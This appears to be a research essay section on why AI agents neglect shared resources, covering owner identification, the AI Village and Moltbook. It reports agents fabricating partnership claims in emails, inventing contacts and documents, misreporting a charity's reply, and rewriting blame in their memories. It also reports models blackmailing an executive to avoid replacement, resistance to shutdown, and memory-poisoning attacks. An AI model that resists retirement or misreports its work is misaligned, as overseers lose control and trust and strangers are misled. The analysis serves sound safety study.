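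A lasting identity is the hardest requirement for short-lived agents to meet. An instance that starts, does damage and stops within an hour will never get its deposit back, whatever the court decides. Refusing such an agent access protects others better than threatening to fine it later.

### How much an owner has to reveal

Identifying agents' owners can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A developer might use an agent to fix privacy software under a pseudonym, because being linked to the project could be dangerous in their country. If every agent showed its owner's legal name, that developer might stop contributing. A public register of owners could also let strangers connect a person's work on unrelated projects.

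Chan and colleagues stress that binding an agent to an identity does not require publishing that identity. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when needed, as internet providers can give criminal investigators information about a customer. The agent could also carry proof that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who that person is. This protects owners better than the public register that Arbel and colleagues propose, but people have to trust the intermediary to keep the names safe and to resist improper requests.

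How much an owner should have to disclose depends on what the identifier is for. Friedman and Resnick describe a blind-signature scheme that gives each person one lasting pseudonym, and even the intermediary doesn't know whose it is. A project's maintainers can use the pseudonym to record an owner's bad conduct and refuse their next agent, but nobody can use it to find the owner and sue them. A project that only wants to keep out repeat offenders could therefore ask for much less information than a bank does.

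### Charging owners for harm to the commons

An owner can protect its good name even while its agents neglect everything its customers don't see. In Kreps's model, customers punish a seller who cheats them. But when an agent leaves a public page out of date, most of the people harmed are not the owner's customers, and they may never learn that the agent was there.

Suppose an agent could correct such a page in five minutes, and the error will waste two minutes for each of 1,000 readers. The correction would save about 33 hours, but none of that time is the owner's. If somebody traced one such omission in 50, a charge worth 250 minutes, or about four hours, would make the correction worthwhile for the owner. That charge is far less than the harm. Session logs might show that the agent had opened the page.

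Such a charge could easily backfire, though. An owner could avoid it by telling agents not to open pages they don't need, and the errors would then go unnoticed as well as uncorrected. It would also be odd to charge one visitor for a fault that hundreds of others had ignored, just because that visitor's log survived. A project would probably do better to pay for corrections or to make reporting faults a condition of access.

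Owner identification is more useful for protecting maintainers' time, because each submission visibly uses some of it. curl's maintainers knew who ran OSS-Scanner. Its reports were mostly useful, so there was no misconduct to punish, but checking them still took time. If a project can tell which agents belong to the same owner, it can charge that owner for reviewing time or limit the owner's open submissions. With a limit of two, an owner running a hundred agents would have to choose the two changes most worth a maintainer's attention.

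## Agents with lasting memories and names: the AI Village and Moltbook

An owner can outlast its agents, but it might be simpler to make the agents last. An agent that kept its name and memory would remember what it had done, others would recognise it, and it would still be around when its neglect began to cause problems. Two public projects have tried this: the AI Village, with a few agents, and Moltbook, with more than a hundred thousand.

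### How the AI Village keeps its agents going

AI Digest, a research project that tracks what AI can do, has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. It began with four agents working two hours a day. It had 27 agents working eight hours a day when Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. Most agents use their model's name, and each has its own computer, email address and GitHub account. They talk in a group chat, and the organisers regularly give them a new goal, such as raising money for charity or selling merchandise.

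According to the organisers' FAQ on the AI Village blog, each agent writes down whatever it wants to keep after taking about 40 actions. A new session then starts with these notes, the earlier ones and the latest messages. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them. A village agent is therefore a chain of short sessions that pass on a file. This chain can continue for a long time. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists 419 days and 43,181 messages for the agent of that name.

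In theory, the agents have good conditions for cooperation. They meet the same partners every day, can expect to meet them again next month, and leave a searchable record. If short lives were the main cause of neglect, the village's shared files should be in good order.

### Many records and few readers

Kozobarich found that the agents wrote exhaustive records but rarely went back to them. They wrote guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and recorded lessons they later had to relearn. A search tool lets them ask about any period of the village's history, but they seldom made practical use of it. One agent, GPT-5.4, wrote that an out-of-date note "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later."

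AI Digest's timeline gives more examples, though a language model wrote the summaries and they may contain mistakes. In the first charity drive, agents tended to write coordination documents instead of raising money. During a week of helping one another with recurring problems, they wrote an elaborate "Mutual-Aid Playbook" while struggling with corrupted documents and duplicate folders.

In May 2026 the organisers gave the agents a day to improve their memories. According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), which a language model also summarised, many of them independently built nearly the same design, a short internal file that pointed to a larger store on GitHub. They also agreed on a format for a common index, and one agent's scanner found more than 118 items across 10 stores. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out why it had once sent another agent the same feedback twice despite a rule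 against this in its memory, and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". To catch duplicates, GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that made an agent fill in four fields before sending a message.

These agents were willing to contribute but neglected upkeep, such as checking whether an old guide was still correct or showing it to someone who needed it. Kozobarich describes a similar result from TerraLingua, a study in which agents in a simulated world could leave written artefacts. The artefacts made knowledge more stable only when other agents read and reworked them. When the researchers encouraged creativity, agents made more artefacts but put less effort into gathering resources, and their society became less stable.

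### Helping and blaming

The agents often helped one another. When Grok 4 couldn't get its website working, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built and published one for it. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that even during a contest to complete the most games, agents announced which games they were beating. Other agents that copied them did better than they would have alone.

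By the summer of 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had become convinced an intelligent adversary was attacking it through its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the organisers asked the other agents to help. Most did so at once, but GPT-5.1 did not want to lose its progress in a game. The agents talked Gemini out of dismantling its firewall, and within nine minutes it had concluded that everything worked. A week later, the correction was still in its memory, but Gemini now blamed its mistakes on software bugs.

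Memory also preserved unfair judgements. In a game with secret saboteurs, the agents voted out one called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day an organiser confirmed that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand. One recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". In the same game, DeepSeek thought it saw a hidden message in the uneven spacing of GPT-5's code, and the agents voted GPT-5 out too.

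Kozobarich and Horwitz, in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, describe how Gemini 2.5 Pro appointed itself coordinator of an anti-poverty project and blamed the other agents' abilities instead of examining its own work. After an organiser explained that many supposed bugs were the agents' own mistakes, Gemini 3 Pro recorded that it had disproved the bugs itself. Indirect reciprocity depends on a reasonably accurate record, but here the agents being judged were also writing the record.

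People outside the village had no such record to consult. While promoting a benefits checker and a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships or users. Only dozens arrived, because the rest went to addresses that didn't exist. Strangers' attention is a common-pool resource, like maintainers' reviewing time, and these agents were careless with it despite having a long future. The organisers now require agents to get approval before contacting people, because the agents often overestimated how much their messages would help the recipients or didn't consider whether they would help at all.

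### Lasting names on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a Reddit-style discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post. Each agent has a lasting handle, a profile, followers and a score called karma. The agents typically use OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. From early February, Moltbook's instructions told each agent to fetch a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and carry it out.

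*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days on Moltbook. About 60 per cent of posts received no comment. Among posts that did, 91 per cent of authors never commented in their own thread. When one agent had responded to another, the other had responded back in only 3.3 per cent of cases. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found a rate of 1.1 per cent in a smaller sample from the first two weeks. *Form Without Function* compares its 3.3 per cent with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms, but the 22 per cent measures mutual following on Twitter, not replies.

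The handles lasted longer than most agents' activity. Of about 54,000 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 93 per cent had been silent for more than two days when the data ended. Some may have returned later. But Li also found that 75 per cent of the agents that had looked autonomous in the early data posted nothing in the days that followed. In Friedman and Resnick's model, turnover this high would leave too few veterans to make newcomers accept poor treatment until they earned trust.

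Many of these agents may also have had little memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents kept none between sessions, but *When Agents Talk* (2026) lists a memory file among the files owners use to configure them, so memory probably varied between agents. Moltbook is therefore mostly a test of what a lasting name can do when the agent using it doesn't last.

### A score that punished almost nobody

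Karma did affect how agents treated one another. An author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post would get a response. Its correlation with follower count is less clear. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost none, while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43.

But karma could hardly deter bad behaviour, because agents almost never downvoted. They cast 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. According to the researchers' automatic classification, ten accounts produced a fifth of all toxic, manipulative or malicious material, yet those accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A downvote takes almost no effort, but it mainly benefits other readers, so nearly every agent was a second-order free-rider, leaving it to others to punish bad behaviour.

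*MoltNet* (2026) gives a more favourable account. It followed 148,000 agents for about a month and found that they responded to social rewards, adopted their communities' norms and enforced them. However, an agent can copy the style of the posts it sees without looking after the site they appear on. *Got a Secret?* (2026) concludes that agents can follow a norm without internalising it, because seeing others follow it is enough. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) also found that the agents' posts became more alike over nearly five months, although some agents resisted this better than others.

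Moltbook's general community was the clearest case of an overused commons. Every posting example in the site's instructions posted to it, and it held 63 per cent of all posts. Of those, 64 per cent were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens. On 14 February, the site told agents not to post financial spam there. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 per cent, from about 24,000 to 4,200 a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues count this as a success for the rule.

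Their other figures make this doubtful. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent, so the number of other posts must also have fallen by about 79 per cent. Most of the drop in cryptocurrency posts would probably have happened without the rule. After another change to the site on 25 February, cryptocurrency's share rose to 53 per cent.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also conclude that agents ignored advice until it became an explicit step in their checklist. A redesign of the checklist around 1 March gives only weak support for this. The new version included an instruction to upvote anything they enjoyed, and the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent. It also made replying to comments on their own posts the first priority, but agents took part in their own threads no more than before. The line "Do NOT post just because it's been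 a while" may have worked better, since daily posts fell by 48 per cent. The data cover only four days after the archived copy of the new checklist, so these effects could have changed later.

### How much people steered

People influenced some of this behaviour. Li reasoned that an agent running on a schedule posts at steady intervals, but posts irregularly when a person prompts it. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 per cent looked autonomous and 55 per cent looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. Six themes made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and an invented religion. Li could trace none of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

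Timing is an imperfect guide, though, because a script's timing can look like a person's. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active lasting agents posted or commented irregularly, yet a quarter of the gaps between their actions were shorter than a second. Some of the worst flooding also looked automatic. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all of them on 5 February.

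Estimates of the number of owners differ greatly. Researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost one owner per agent among 106,916 linked accounts on the social network X. These estimates may describe different groups, since only about 121,000 agents had ever posted. One person can also open several X accounts. An early security flaw let people post under any agent's name, so for a time a handle was poor evidence of who had written a post.

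One agent, eudaemon_0, did take up a problem that affected the others. In eleven days it wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments, mostly about how agents could trust one another, and it warned that the files defining their identities were exposed. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that this campaign closely matched the agent's work for its owner, building a security tool for agents. Other agents might have benefited from the campaign, but the owner's interest explains it at least as well as the agent's own stake in Moltbook does.

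### What a comparison group would show

Neither project shows whether lasting names or memories made agents more careful, because neither ran otherwise identical short-lived agents for comparison. Tekofsky calls the village's events "existence proofs", meaning they show what can happen but not how often or why. Because each model has only one memory, the organisers can't tell a model's habits from the effects of its history. In a few trials, a single agent working alone was typically about as effective as the whole village, which suggests that the company of other lasting agents did not help much with the work.

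The organisers could run the missing comparison fairly easily. They have already added a second instance of Claude Opus 4.5, using different software, and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. They could add another instance that started every day with an empty memory file but could still read the shared GitHub projects. If it looked after those projects as well as the others did, that care would not depend on personal memory.

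### What an instance treats as itself

A long life gives an agent a stake in the future only if the agent counts later sessions as its own. People usually take this for granted, but an agent in the AI Village learns about its past from a file. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, "I inherit myself in summary form." An instance could also identify with the model's weights, which run in many places at once, or with a persona, which is a character that a developer could carry over to a new model.

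This choice seems to have practical effects. In experiments by Douglas and colleagues, telling a model that it was the instance, the weights or the persona changed its behaviour. The table shows how the choice would matter for an agent that cared only about what it regarded as itself.

| What the agent treats as itself | Who gains if it corrects a stale page | What it loses if a new model replaces the old one |
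|---|---|---|
| The instance | Only others | At most the rest of its session |
| The weights | Its own later sessions, as well as others | All its later sessions |
| The persona | Later sessions with the same character, as well as others | Little, if the new model keeps the character |

Suppose correcting a shared page takes five minutes and saves 30 seconds in each of 1,000 later sessions of the same model. An agent that identifies with the model's weights would count the later savings as its own and come out more than eight hours ahead, while one that identifies with the current instance would only lose five minutes. But the first agent also has more reason to resist when its developer wants to retire those weights. Encouraging agents to think of themselves as lasting could therefore protect the page but also make the agents harder to replace.

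### Copies whose choices are linked

If copies are certain to make the same choice, each does better by contributing, even if it cares only about its own payoff. Copies of one model are nearly identical, but they are only likely to make the same choice.

The public goods game from CoopEval shows how strong the link has to be. Let ρ be how much more likely each of the other players is to contribute when this player does than when it doesn't. Contributing costs a player 0.5 after its own share of the pot, and each unit from another player brings it 0.5. With two other players, it can expect to gain

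2 × 0.5 × ρ = ρ,

so contributing is worthwhile if ρ is above 0.5.

The standard objection is that the copies' choices are linked but don't influence one another. Whatever the others do, each copy is 0.5 better off keeping its unit. Evidential decision theory counts what a choice reveals about the other copies, while causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. Experiments by Za and colleagues suggest that some models respond to the link.

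Even if linked choices are a good reason to cooperate, the link weakens when copies have different tasks or owners. Suppose owners' instructions determine 70 per cent of the copies' decisions, and only the rest depend on shared reasoning. Then ρ is at most 0.3, and a copy no longer gains by contributing.

The argument is weaker still if the group includes other models. In a very large group where the pot still grows by half, ρ multiplied by the copies' share of the group must exceed about two-thirds. If the copies make up half the group, even perfect agreement among them is not enough.

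Agents that think alike can also create work for everyone else. A stale page needs only one correction, but if 100 copies of an agent notice it and reason identically, the maintainers get either 100 pull requests or none. If each copy instead acted with a probability of 1 in 100, they would submit one correction on average, but about 37 per cent of the time none would act. A public list where one agent can claim the job would work better.

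### Why persistence may be unsafe

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI doesn't require agents with lasting goals. People could instead use many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A service for designing a part would finish the design and stop, and people would decide what to do with the design. Because the service's goal ends with the task, it would have little reason to gather power or avoid being switched off afterwards. On this view, the short future that might lead an agent to neglect a commons also makes it safer.

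Some tests support the concern about agents that want to keep running. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers handled email for a fictional company. They learned that an executive planned to replace them and found evidence that he was having an affair. Many threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the results show that models can do this under pressure, but not how often they would do it in ordinary work. The Palisade shutdown experiments that Arbel and colleagues cite also support the concern.

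Persistent agents would lose less from retirement if it were reversible. Tekofsky says that agents who leave the village can return with their memories intact. An agent that expected to return would have less reason to fight replacement, though it might still object if it had an unfinished goal.

Memory also allows mistakes to last. Village agents once invented a document and spent a day looking for it. When people told them it didn't exist, they took this for gaslighting, and a later history of the village praised them for trusting "their collective experience over official pronouncements". The agents also offered their benefits checker to the charity Heifer International, which politely declined. They recorded the reply as proof that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer was using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

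Nobody had attacked the agents' memories in either case. Kozobarich describes an experiment in which agents heard other agents present persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and later remembered the falsehoods as true. Someone could also plant false memories deliberately, as in the attack that Hu and colleagues cite. Starting each session without personal memory would prevent an agent from carrying such beliefs forward, but it would also erase corrections, such as the one that ended Gemini's belief in an imaginary adversary.

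### Memory that belongs to the institution

An organisation can keep useful knowledge without giving each agent a lasting memory. The team in *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) keeps its goals, specifications, meeting transcripts and key documents in one store that people and agents consult, so a new instance can start with the team's knowledge. Some of the team's agents mark the text they add and link it to a ledger, so that others can tell it from human writing. Agents can also use outside memory that nobody designed for them. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026), agents taking timed tests left answers and notices for one another on public wikis.

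An institution's memory is easier to correct than dozens of agents' private memories. If an agent records a false claim, the person responsible can compare it with the original log, fix it once and decide what later instances should see. The agents can stop when their tasks end, as Drexler recommends. The village's search tool partly works this way, because another AI answers each question from the full chat transcript instead of an agent's own summary.

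But the store is itself a commons that needs upkeep, and one error in it can mislead everyone. In the AI Village, o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and the other agents believed it existed, which wasted more than eight hours of each agent's time. Marking who wrote each entry makes such an error easier to trace, provided someone checks the entries.

A common store also has no effect if agents don't read it, and reading it doesn't give them a reason to care what happens later. A project can deal with the first problem by loading the relevant entries at the start of every session. It can deal with the second by making upkeep part of the task. For example, before an agent submits its work, the software can prompt it to report any outdated pages it opened. The agent can do this at the end of its only session, and a maintainer can decide later whether to act on the report.
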